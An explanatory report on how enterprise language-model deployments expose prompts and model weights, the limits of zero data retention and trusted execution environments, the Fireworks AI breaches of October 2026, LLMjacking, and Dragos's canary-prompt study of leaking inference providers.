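# How enterprise language-model deployments expose data and model weights, and what trusted execution environments protect

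## What an enterprise deployment holds and who can read it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Training a leading model is expensive and produces a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of that file can run the model. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. Many companies have another firm do this because it requires expensive graphics processors (GPUs) and because the owners of the strongest models do not release the weights. So a bank or hospital that wants to use an LLM usually sends its documents to a machine that another firm runs.

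That machine holds two secrets, the customer's data and the model owner's weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes the risk to each party. The customer has to send its most sensitive records to a service it does not control, and the owner of a model running on a remote server has to worry that an administrator there will copy it.

Other parties are involved besides these two. An inference provider is a company that runs models on its own or rented machines for paying customers. A cloud operator may own those machines, other customers share them, and outside attackers try to get in. One company often fills several roles. OpenAI, for example, owns its models and also serves them. *Tyche* (2025), a design for isolating programs in a public cloud, assumes the least trust among these parties. The user trusts neither the cloud operator nor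 the model owner with prompts, the model owner trusts neither of the others with the weights, and the cloud operator trusts nobody. Few real customers start from this assumption, but it is useful for asking what each party could read if it chose to.

### The path of one request

Suppose a bank employee asks a model to summarise a client's file before a meeting. The employee types one sentence, and the bank's application adds the file, standing instructions and perhaps earlier messages. In one feature of Microsoft's Azure cloud, the hosting service instead searches a data source that the customer has connected and appends the results to the prompt. Either way, the prompt is much more revealing than the question. At this point the bank's own people can read it, including whoever administers the application and its logs.

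The request may then go to a gateway, a service that passes requests on to one of several inference providers. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) names OpenRouter, LiteLLM, Cloudflare AI Gateway and Portkey as examples. Companies like gateways because one connection reaches many models. Transport-layer security (TLS), the encryption that web browsers use, protects the connection only as far as the gateway. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the gateway closes the bank's encrypted session and opens a second one to the provider. In between, the prompt, the answer and any access keys in the traffic are in the gateway's memory as plain text.

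The gateway's operator can also change that text. A dishonest operator could substitute a cheaper model, or alter a command that an AI agent (a model that can use software tools) is about to run on the employee's computer, and the bank's software could not detect either change. Even an honest operator that stores no prompts by default collects some data. OpenRouter records the length and delay of every request and samples a small number of prompts to categorize them.

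The next party to handle the data is the inference provider, which may use another company to receive requests. When a customer sends a request to the American or European address of OpenAI's API (the interface through which programs reach the model), OpenAI has the network company Cloudflare decrypt it inside that region, so Cloudflare's equipment also handles the text.

The inference server then loads the prompt into GPU memory. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the GPU first processes the whole prompt at once and then produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every token, it goes through the complete set of weights again, together with stored intermediate results for the conversation so far, called the key-value cache. For a long conversation, this cache can fill tens of gigabytes. On an ordinary server, the prompt and the weights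 are therefore unencrypted in the same memory while the GPU generates the answer. An administrator with full rights over the machine can read both, and so can whoever controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer among several virtual ones. On a rented machine, that is the cloud operator.

Other customers are not supposed to see anything, but their requests run on the same equipment, and Noor and colleagues count leaks between customers among the risks of sharing it. Some of these leaks come through side channels, which are by-products such as timing and message sizes that reveal information without showing the content itself.

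Some data from a request remains after the model has answered. To avoid reprocessing repeated prompts, OpenAI may keep encrypted key-value data on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic holds the equivalent data only in memory and deletes it soon after the cache period ends.

The log is usually the copy of prompts and answers that is kept longest. By default OpenAI keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* likewise gives 30 days as the normal limit, with exceptions for legal duties, enforcement of its usage policy and separate agreements. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* allows prompts that automated classifiers flag as suspicious to be kept for up to 90 days and reviewed by authorised employees.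 Microsoft also lets its staff read flagged prompts, request by request and with a manager's approval. An outside attacker who reaches the log may get a month of requests, whereas breaking into an inference server exposes the requests passing through it at the time.

The summary travels back through the same points and is again in plain text at each one. Exposing it may harm the bank more than exposing the prompt, because the summary condenses the client's file to its important parts.

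### Why encryption does not close the gap

Security engineers distinguish data at rest (on a disk), data in transit (on a network) and data in use (in memory, during processing). Ordinary encryption protects data on disks and networks well, because someone who steals a drive or taps a cable can't read the data without the key. But a GPU normally needs unencrypted numbers to run a model, so the server needs the key to decrypt the prompt and the weights first. Microsoft's terms include this limit for models that customers have adapted with their own data. Microsoft encrypts these models at rest "when not deployed for inferencing".

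Homomorphic encryption is an exception because it allows arithmetic on encrypted data, so a server can compute an answer to a prompt it never decrypts. *Cerium* (2025), a system that spreads this computation over several GPUs, protects the prompt without requiring the user to trust any hardware or software on the server. The length of the prompt and the number of tokens in the answer remain visible, and the user gets no proof that the server computed the answer correctly. The weights stay unencrypted on the server, so *Cerium* does not protect a model owner who distrusts it.

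### Zero data retention and trusted execution environments

Most enterprise customers rely on zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to store prompts and answers after it has served a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) uses the word "promise", and customers have to apply for ZDR. ZDR covers storage, but the prompt is still in the server's memory while the model works, and customers cannot inspect the provider's machines to check whether any data remains. Microsoft shows approved Azure customers a field recording that logging for abuse monitoring is off, but that is still Microsoft's account of its own systems.

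Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It may also store data when a ZDR customer uses features that depend on storage, such as file uploads and batch jobs. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its API to block such features, so a developer can use one without noticing that ZDR doesn't cover it.

Gateways apply their own definitions of retention. OpenRouter does not count a prompt cached in a provider's memory as retained. By default, its self-serve customers who turn on ZDR can still reach endpoints that keep some prompts for safety reasons. These include Google's, because from October 18, 2026, Google may keep flagged prompts that reach its models this way for up to 90 days. When a customer connects its own endpoint, OpenRouter relies on the customer's description of the retention terms.

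This promise has become harder to keep for the most capable models. Starting with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that serious misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and a system that discards each exchange at once cannot connect them. Many companies in regulated industries found this rule difficult to accept, so Anthropic lets them keep the monitoring logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. OpenAI has a comparable scheme, Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems report the category and severity of suspected misuse to OpenAI but withhold the text. Both schemes help a bank that worries about a provider's log, but they protect only the log, and the prompt must still be in memory for the model to answer it.

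Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data in memory, while it is in use, from the people and software that run the machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor or machine whose memory the host system cannot read, even with full administrator rights. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which code runs in a TEE. A remote party can check the signature and compare the code with what it expected before sending any secrets.

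Attestation identifies the code that is running but doesn't show whether it is safe, so a program that copies every prompt to a third party can still be attested accurately. Xie and colleagues therefore urge designers to use a small trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. In their gateway design, only the 851 lines of code that carry requests and answers run inside the TEE. Billing and account selection stay outside, where the operator can see them.

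### Four arrangements

How much any of this matters to the bank depends on where the model runs.

| Arrangement | Who controls the machine | What lies exposed there | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner's API | The model owner, or its cloud operator | The customer's prompts and answers | Contract and retention rules |
| Model rented through a cloud | The cloud operator | Prompts and answers, and the owner's weights | Contracts with the cloud operator |
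| Open-weight model the company hosts | The company | Prompts and answers, to its own administrators | Internal access controls |
| Proprietary model on the customer's machines | The customer | The owner's weights | A TEE with attestation |

When customers use a model through its owner's API, the weights are fairly safe from them without special measures. *SpliTEE* (2026), a design for private inference, treats the weights as hidden from the user because the model sits on a remote server, though it excludes attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers from its scope. The data customers send goes to that server, so keeping the model remote does not protect it.

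When an enterprise rents a model through a cloud, the cloud operator holds the prompts and answers instead of the model owner. In Bedrock, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS copies the owner's model into accounts that AWS's own team runs. According to AWS's *Data protection*, model owners cannot enter those accounts and so cannot see logs, prompts or answers. Microsoft gives the same assurance about OpenAI's models on Azure. A bank that already keeps its records with the cloud operator may take on little extra risk, but the model owner must now trust that operator with its weights.

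The separation between cloud operator and model owner has not always been complete. In June 2026 Securosis, a security research firm, accused AWS of breaking the guarantee that had brought regulated companies to Bedrock, that model owners would never see their data. One of Bedrock's retention settings, which AWS requires for certain models, lets AWS share customers' data with the model owner. However, AWS's newer *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, that its own staff may review what classifiers flag, and that it does not pass the material on. Eligible customers have zero data retention (ZDR) on these models until the end of 2026.

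Google and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of where retained data goes on Google's cloud. Google Cloud tells users of Claude Fable 5 that they must agree to share retained data with Anthropic, while Anthropic writes that the data stays within the cloud provider's environment. A customer would have to settle this in its contract. On AWS, a customer would also have to check which product it had bought, because Anthropic processes the data on "Claude Platform on AWS" and AWS processes it on Bedrock.

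A company can avoid all of these outsiders by running an open-weight model itself, since the owner of such a model has published the weights for anyone to download. The weights are then not secret, unless the company has trained the model further on its own data. The prompts stay in the building, but they can still be read there. *DICOMPUTE* (2026) distinguishes control over where data sits and who administers it from confidentiality during execution, and notes that local hosting can provide that control while leaving plain text readable by the host's administrators. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examined consumer software for running models locally and considered weaker attackers than an administrator, such as another program under the same user account or another client on the network. It found that prompts could remain readable in memory, on disk or to other clients. These were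 desktop systems, and a bank's servers should be better maintained, but the same places need checking. If the company rents its servers, the cloud operator is again an outsider who might read the prompts.

The customer's and vendor's positions reverse when a proprietary model runs on the customer's own machines. Google sells its Gemini models this way. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer buys and maintains Google-certified hardware, Google supplies and manages the software, and the data stays on the customer's premises. SC Media lists GovTech Singapore and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early adopters.

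Here the customer controls the machine room and the administrator accounts and has physical access to the processors, so the exposed asset is Google's weights. A contract would forbid copying them, but a single copy would be enough to run the model elsewhere, and Google might never find out. Google therefore runs the models in confidential virtual machines, each contained entirely in a TEE. In *What Is Confidential Computing?*, the chipmaker NVIDIA markets the technology to model owners as a way to protect weights on infrastructure they do not own.

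According to Red Hat, the weights in such a deployment arrive encrypted, and the model owner releases the key only after attestation shows that the destination is a genuine TEE running the expected software. The customer also needs attestation, because the software inside the TEE comes from the model owner and the customer's administrators cannot see what it does with the prompts. *Tyche* lets the part that holds the model communicate only with a part the customer has verified, so prompts cannot leave any other way.

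## The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026

Fireworks AI, an inference provider in San Mateo, California, runs open-weight models for other companies and lets customers test models and train them further on their own data. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that it has more than 10,000 customers. Attackers got into its systems twice in October 2026, and three customers, Notion, Uber and Cursor, have since told their users that they lost data. As far as Fireworks knows, the attackers never reached the prompts passing through its inference service.

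### The two intrusions

*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the public statements of all the companies involved. On October 6 Fireworks found someone using its internal credentials, the keys and tokens that its own staff and software use to log in. The intruder had used them to read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. An evaluation job runs a model on test questions and scores the answers. An environment variable is a setting that a program reads when it starts, and developers often put keys there so that the program can log in to other services. Some of these customers had done this, so the intruder now had keys to systems outside Fireworks.

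Fireworks said in its first bulletin, published on October 9, that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic. By mid-November it had not explained how the attacker obtained the internal credentials.

The later intrusion began on October 23 with a security incident at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. A day later the attacker reached those machines through the provider and ran an unauthorised program on them, and more customer data leaked as a result. The Ukrainian news agency УНН reported that the attackers gained access to tens of thousands of files (*Стартап Fireworks AI, який підтримує Nvidia, зламали вдруге за кілька тижнів*, 2026).

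By then Fireworks had hired Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and on November 9 Fireworks published a longer list of losses. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of that update, reports that the attackers reached account and billing records, including addresses, invoices, balances and usage, along with the names and descriptions of what customers kept on the platform. Fireworks does not store payment card numbers, so those were not exposed. From a smaller group of accounts the attackers also took secrets, parts of datasets and unfinished model weights, which are less useful to a thief than a finished model. Fireworks detected the October 24 intrusion the same day and has seen no successful break-in to its customer-facing systems since October 25.

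### Stored data and live requests

Fireworks found no impact on its inference service or on its Training SDK and Nexus products. All three run with zero data retention (ZDR) by default, and 杨 reports that Fireworks has no evidence that prompts or answers leaked.

ZDR gives some reason to believe this, since a thief could have caught only the prompts being processed at the time. A dataset stays in storage until someone deletes it, and anyone with a valid credential can copy all of it at once with the same commands the customer uses. Training, evaluation and analysis usually require a stored copy, because ordinary training goes over the same examples repeatedly, evaluation needs the same questions each time to make scores comparable, and analysis looks back over weeks or months of use.

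Whether Fireworks keeps a copy of the customer's data matters more than whether the job is training or inference. Fireworks runs its Training SDK with zero data retention (ZDR), but for batch inference the customer uploads requests together as a file, which is stored as a dataset. After the breach, Fireworks temporarily disabled self-service dataset uploads and downloads for both batch inference and training.

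"No evidence" is still a weak assurance. Fireworks used the phrase on October 9 about datasets and training data, then reported a month later that attackers had reached both secrets and datasets. The October 9 statement may have been true at the time, since some of the loss came with the October 24 intrusion. Customers' accounts give some support to the assurance about live requests. Cursor, which had sent live requests through Fireworks, states that active inference requests were not exposed, and Notion's losses are consistent with that.

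### What Notion, Uber and Cursor lost

Notion makes software for notes and shared documents, with an AI assistant built in. It used Fireworks to serve open-weight models inside its product and to run classification jobs, in which a model sorts past chats into categories. These jobs supported Insights, a feature that shows customers how their staff use AI. Notion (2026) reports that it found chat transcripts collected for Insights in the stolen dataset and that no other feature was affected. Both uses involved processing customers' text with a model on Fireworks' machines, but only Insights needed a collection of old chats.

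The loss affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most of the transcripts had no label identifying their author or workspace, and they did not include the results of tool calls, the data an assistant fetches from other software. That makes them harder to exploit, though a chat can easily contain a client's name or a password. Notion advises affected customers to treat the transcripts as exposed and replace any credentials they pasted into a chat.

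Notion could learn what it had lost only from Fireworks, and the news came in pieces:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2 | Fireworks reports a small stolen dataset, which turns out to hold synthetic test data |
| November 3 | Notion disconnects its systems from Fireworks |
| November 4 | Notion deletes all its data at Fireworks |
| November 6 | Fireworks warns that the attackers may have reached customer data |
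| November 8 | Fireworks confirms the final dataset |
| November 9 | Notion writes to the affected customers |

Notion reacted within hours of the first message, but deleting its data on November 4 could not remove the copies the attackers already had. Its customers learned of the breach more than two weeks after the later intrusion.

Uber's records were more sensitive. Uber had built a cloud storage environment for Fireworks that held images of driver's licences. CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's License Records* (2026) reports that attackers entered it with internal credentials stolen from the provider and took the images, along with names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers.

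The first public counts of people affected were far too low. EconoTimes' *Uber Leaves Total Number Affected Unknown in Driver License Breach* (2026) added up filings from Rhode Island (1,873 people), Massachusetts (2,567) and South Carolina (3,430) for a total of 7,870. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) reports a nationwide figure of 149,346 from regulatory disclosures, about nineteen times as many. Uber has found no misuse so far and is offering the drivers free credit monitoring, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026).

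Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials on October 6 and began to contain it. On October 7, Uber's storage still accepted the stolen credentials, and the attackers got in. Uber could have shut them out, but it did not hear from Fireworks until October 9, and its own alarms did not go off because the login was valid.

Also on October 9, Fireworks announced that it had no evidence of access to customers' datasets. Both statements can be true if the bulletin described only Fireworks' own platform, because the licence images were in Uber's storage. But a customer who read only the bulletin could easily have missed that its own storage was at risk.

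Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, suffered the longest chain of damage. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, its supplier Fireworks exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. The key opened a storage bucket (a cloud folder) that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks. The bucket held traces, which are records of what coding agents did during users' sessions. Most dated from 2025, and all came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was permitted to use their sessions for training.

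The attacker copied the traces. Fewer than 0.05% of users outside Privacy Mode had traces exposed, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had traces containing API credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these credentials to reach some of the online business tools that Cursor uses and found archived source code, support conversations, contact details and credentials that users had sent to the support team.

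On October 29, the attacker used another stolen credential to place malicious copies of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the cache that serves Cursor's extension marketplace. At most 5,000 users may have received one in the roughly 11 hours before Cursor removed them. Anthropic had not published the copies, and no flaw in its product made this possible. Cursor took the marketplace offline, replaced every credential in use on its internal systems and moved all inference away from Fireworks. It last saw the attacker on November 1 and blocked that attempt.

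All three customers trace their losses to Fireworks, but David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused them. Uber's loss came before October 24, so the later break-in cannot explain it. Cursor and Notion have not said when the attackers copied their data.

### The trade in stolen model access

Fireworks blames a financially motivated group that practises LLMjacking, the theft and resale of access to large language models. Bot Mutiny reports in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) that it could not check this attribution.

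The scheme works because running a strong model costs money for every token. A thief connects a company's stolen API key or login token to an unofficial gateway. Buyers pay the thief to send requests through the gateway, and the model's provider bills the company. A key therefore has resale value even if the account holds no data.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with the incident responders of Google's subsidiary Mandiant, appeared a week before Fireworks' update. In the passages that Greig quotes, it compares LLMjacking with cryptojacking, the use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Cryptojacking drains resources gradually, whereas LLMjacking can run up large charges within hours. In some incidents the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone revoked the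 access. These are the worst cases among companies that called in Mandiant, so they are a poor guide to the typical loss. The victims were finance, retail, technology and transport organisations in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region.

The thieves have also begun to specialise. Some groups break in and hand the access to others, who resell it. Google's researchers expect attackers to automate the search for exposed tokens and to exploit weaknesses in model-routing software such as gateways.

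Attackers had shown the same interest in keys held by suppliers earlier in 2026. Braintrust, which stores its customers' keys for AI providers, warned them to replace those keys after an intrusion. SecurityWeek reported one affected customer and three more with suspicious spikes in their AI usage. Jaime Blasco of the security firm Nudge Security thought the keys probably belonged to companies including Box, Dropbox, Stripe and Notion.

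If Fireworks is right about the motive, the thieves weren't targeting the drivers whose licences leaked. Thieves looking for model access collect whatever keys they find and learn later what each one opens. A search for tokens to resell can also turn up a folder of identity documents, so a company can't assume its data is safe just because the thieves want something else.

### Ordinary controls and the limits of a TEE

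How far a thief can get with a stolen key depends on its scope. The credentials stolen from Fireworks gave access to the storage that Uber had built for the supplier and, Uber says, to no other Uber system. Cursor had also limited its key, to reading one bucket, but read access was enough to expose the secrets in the traces, and the damage spread because some of those secrets gave access to other systems.

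Cursor has since extended network restrictions across its service providers so that a stolen credential won't work outside its intended location. Such a restriction could also have addressed Uber's problem by refusing valid logins from unfamiliar networks, but not if the attackers were working from inside Fireworks' own network.

The October 24 intrusion started on development machines, where engineers experiment, and ended with customer data leaking, so Fireworks had not fully separated development from the production systems and data that serve customers. Synthetic data is one remedy, and the test set that Fireworks first reported to Notion did no harm when attackers took it. Fireworks has since withdrawn excess permissions, tightened the network paths between systems and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment.

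A customer can lose only as much data as it hands over. Most of Cursor's stolen traces were at least nine months old, so deleting them sooner would have left fewer to steal. Users of Privacy Mode lost no prompts or code, because Cursor did not put their sessions in the bucket. OpenAI had a less serious breach in November 2025, when an attacker broke into Mixpanel, a company that measured traffic on its developer website. The attacker exported identifying details of some users, but OpenAI reports that no chats, API requests or keys were exposed.

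David recommends that companies also practise cutting off a supplier quickly. Notion and Uber both did so promptly once they knew, but they had already lost the data. A company in Uber's position depends on its supplier to warn it early, so the three days between October 6 and October 9 matter as much as the speed of the disconnection.

A TEE around the inference servers would not have prevented the losses that Uber and Cursor describe. The attackers did not need to read a server's memory, because the storage systems gave the files to anyone with a valid credential. A TEE also does not stop LLMjacking, because a thief with a stolen API key looks like a paying customer. The TEE would protect the thief's prompts, and the victim would still be billed.

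Encrypting the stored data and releasing the key only to attested code, as some vendors do for model weights, would have been more useful. Attackers who copied Uber's licence images would then have been unable to read them. However, any processing of the images would have had to run inside a TEE, and staff who needed to view them would have needed separate access, with credentials that someone could steal.

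The October 24 intrusion is closer to the threat that confidential computing addresses, because the attacker came through the company hosting the machines. A confidential virtual machine could have blocked the attacker if they used the host's control over the hardware to read memory. But if they instead used logins that the host held for the development machines, they could have entered as an authorised user and read whatever that user could read. Fireworks' public statement that the attacker "used" the provider to reach its machines is consistent with either explanation.

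## Two million planted secrets and what happened to them

Fireworks believes that its attackers never reached live prompts, but its customers have no way to check. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos tested from the outside whether AI services leak live prompts. They sent about two million prompts to widely used services, hid fake secrets called canaries in each one and watched for anyone using them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports breaches at three providers, theft of prompts and privacy settings that had no effect.

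HD Moore is Dragos's chief research officer and the creator of Metasploit, a well-known tool for testing whether computers can be broken into. Dragos sells security products, including network monitoring and threat detection, so it gains when companies worry about their suppliers. In the full title of his post, Moore tells readers that their AI supply chain needs canaries. Since the post appeared on November 19, Together AI and MiniMax have published accounts that support parts of it, and OpenRouter has acted on it.

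### How a canary works

Each prompt contained its own web links and login details, which Dragos used nowhere else. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) describes the login details as real AWS keys to empty accounts that record every attempt to get in. Anyone who tries such a key must have got it, directly or indirectly, from the one prompt that included it.

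Suppose Dragos creates a key, puts it in a prompt about a faulty script and sends the prompt, marked ZDR, through a gateway to provider A. It records the key, time, model, gateway, provider and privacy setting. Five hours later, the AWS log shows a login attempt with that key from a rented server. Dragos looks up the key and learns which prompt someone read and that the ZDR setting was on.

The source of the leak is still unknown. It could be the gateway, provider A, or another company that either of them forwarded the prompt to, so Dragos would check which other planted keys were used. If keys sent to provider A through other gateways were also used, but keys sent through this gateway to other providers were not, the leak is probably at provider A. A prompt sent directly to one provider has fewer places to leak.

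To find out which companies a prompt passed through, Dragos also included in each request a link to an image on its own server. Any system that fetched the image revealed its address and the time. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred of them included a system it could not identify. It also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

An opened link is weaker evidence of harmful intent than a used key. Programs open links for many reasons, such as scanning for viruses or searching the web, so a visit shows only that something processed the prompt. Using a key to log in to a stranger's cloud account is much harder to explain innocently.

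### Three providers that had not noticed

Attackers stole data from three inference providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests as well. That is likely, because the providers processed the bait alongside ordinary traffic and the attackers could not easily have taken only the bait.

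The largest breach involved a couple of hundred AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key only once, all to the same provider, during a few short periods in late October, and the attacker got every request from those periods. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider rejected before any model ran. Dragos therefore thinks the attacker copied requests as they arrived, before they reached the machines that run the models. KBY Technologies notes that this is an interpretation and that nobody has confirmed the cause.

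If Dragos is right, a ZDR setting could not have protected those requests, because the attacker made a separate copy of them. Running the model in a TEE would not have been enough either if the provider decrypted requests before they reached the TEE. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked ZDR. Moore said that a privacy flag does not help once an attacker is inside.

The thieves got nothing from the empty accounts, but they behaved much like the LLMjacking groups that Google has described. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), they tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for files and further secrets, and tried to create credentials for Amazon's model service and add their own users so that they could return.

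One attacker seems to have been inside two of the providers at once, since a single rented server used secrets from both in quick succession. On November 1, this attacker also started using an AI-driven penetration-testing tool, but only to check that its existing keys still worked.

The inference provider Together AI has explained how an outsider obtained samples of its customers' prompts. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that the company had collected the samples for routine software testing and kept them in a private online repository. They came from requests to three models, mostly on four days in June and July, and Together says the collection was authorised. An AI coding agent working for the company then accidentally published a credential for the repository, and the outsider used it to download the samples. TrustList's *Together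 AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that the outsider then tested secrets found in them.

The samples included five of the researchers' fake credentials, so the study and the company's account support each other here. Dragos has not named its three providers, and it is unclear whether Together is one of them. The cause also differed from the one Dragos suspects in the October thefts. The intruder at Together needed a stored copy, as the thieves at Fireworks did.

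### Marketplace sellers who read the traffic

Dragos also found people reading prompts without breaking into any system. On an open inference marketplace, anyone can offer to run a model, and requests go to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers set very low prices, turned on request logging and read the prompts they received. Dragos has not named the marketplace or linked it to OpenRouter.

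These sellers looked like individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed the login attempts by hand. The same computer tested several of the planted AWS keys.

Dragos had sent one of those keys through another router, whose operator was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. Until then, a stranger at home could still have read the prompts of a customer who had deliberately avoided the marketplace. A confidentiality agreement with the router's operator would not have bound that stranger, and the customer would not have known to ask anyone else for one.

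### A laboratory that opened the links

The third group of findings concerns a Chinese AI laboratory that Moore's post does not name. Between July and October, its systems opened the planted links in over half of the test prompts that reached its models, and in about two thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". The marked prompts may have differed in other ways, such as the route they took, but there is no sign that the setting made the laboratory's systems less likely to open a link.

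Prompts sent to American hosting companies that resell the laboratory's models also reached the laboratory. Links in those prompts set off the same visits, so a customer who chose an American supplier for privacy could still have the text end up in China.

Later, someone using a different cloud tried to download private code repositories that the prompts had mentioned. Dragos saw this only for prompts sent to this laboratory's models.

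One link appeared in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt containing it. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos's complaint to the provider had included only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have got the rest elsewhere. According to The Hacker News, the conclusion was that this person was reading a stored copy of the full prompt, but a stored copy of the link alone would have been enough. The post may have come from staff investigating the complaint, but they too could have found the full link only if someone had kept it.

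### How OpenRouter and MiniMax responded

OpenRouter published *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) on November 22. It removed three providers from its gateway and withdrew ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). It also notified the customers who might have been affected and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

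OpenRouter removed some of the 125 endpoints only as a precaution, so not every removal means a promise was broken. As of December 1 it had not named the three providers it dropped, and nobody has said whether they are the three that Dragos found breached. OpenRouter does link to public notices from Together, Novita and Phala. Novita's notice concerns requests to MiniMax models, and Phala runs models in TEEs.

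OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continually. It is also checking network paths for providers that forward requests to others. An endpoint must pass validation before it becomes eligible for ZDR again.

송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, reports that OpenRouter emailed users to warn that third parties might have read prompts and answers from models developed and served by MiniMax, a Chinese company. Someone or something had opened test links 40 to 130 hours after the researchers sent them. OpenRouter advised users to replace their keys and removed MiniMax's ZDR label, as 财新网's *MiniMax聊天应用因“色情内容”遭苹果下架* (2026) also reports.

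*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises MiniMax's own account, published on November 24. A security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including requests marked ZDR, saved them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax says the system recorded only web addresses and IP addresses, and reports no sign of prompts or answers reaching third parties in the requests it checked. It has deleted the saved addresses and turned the mechanism off on the forwarding routes it has confirmed.

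This explanation fits the delay of several days, because the system must have stored a link to open it later. MiniMax presents the loss as small, but a link can be the most sensitive part of a prompt. Many companies share documents by private link, and anyone with the link can open the document.

The explanation does not account for everything that was observed. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Dragos had identified MiniMax as the company whose cloud exposed confidential data, including data from users who had opted out of storage. The visits to the links stopped on October 22, and researchers then saw attempts to download private code mentioned in prompts to MiniMax. They also saw unusual traffic from the Moscow region related to the links, but could not confirm that anyone there had opened them. MiniMax did not comment on the Feishu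 chat or the code downloads. The link in the chat could have come from MiniMax's saved addresses, but an automatic scanner does not explain why people were sharing it. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) dates the Reuters report to November 26 and describes the parties that opened the links as unidentified.

Atlas Cloud, an American company that resells MiniMax's models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told users of three of the models to treat every secret they had sent as exposed. Chinese rules forbid AI services from unlawfully keeping identifiable records of users' inputs, but they apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Foreign companies that reach MiniMax through a gateway or reseller must therefore rely on their contracts.

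### Whether providers kept their ZDR promises

MiniMax most clearly broke its promise, since it says its own system recorded links from ZDR requests. It is less clear whether providers broke theirs in the thefts. An attacker who copies requests as they arrive gets the ZDR ones too, so a bank's client file can leak even if the provider kept its promise and stored nothing.

The marketplace cases show a gap in the ZDR promise. The setting binds the company that receives the request, but the next company to handle the data may never have agreed to it.

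OpenRouter customers can restrict each request to ZDR endpoints. A separate setting can exclude providers that may store data, but these providers are allowed by default. Turning off training in the account settings excludes only providers that train on customers' data, not those that store it without training on it. All these settings depend on accurate information about the providers, and OpenRouter recently had to correct the labels on 125 endpoints.

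Dragos recommends choosing the underlying providers by hand and avoiding reseller marketplaces. Sending sensitive material straight to the company that runs the model leaves the fewest parties who can read it, although that company can still be breached or share the data. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list for running a model in-house costs $6,950, but Dragos thinks self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work. A company can also plant canaries in its own prompts and treat any use of one as a break-in.

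### What the canaries could not detect

A canary detects a reader only if that reader uses it. Someone who copies prompts to train a model or learn a competitor's plans has no reason to log in to an AWS account, and neither does a thief who suspects a trap. Three breached providers is therefore a minimum, and a provider whose canaries nobody used may still have been breached.

The study also gives no rate of theft. In October one attacker took every seeded request that one provider received during a few short periods, but this is little evidence of how likely an average prompt is to be stolen. Dragos could see a theft only while it was sending prompts, so it can't tell how long each attacker had been copying traffic. It also can't count the real documents taken, because the thieves it detected were looking for keys, and a stolen patient record would not have produced a login attempt to detect.

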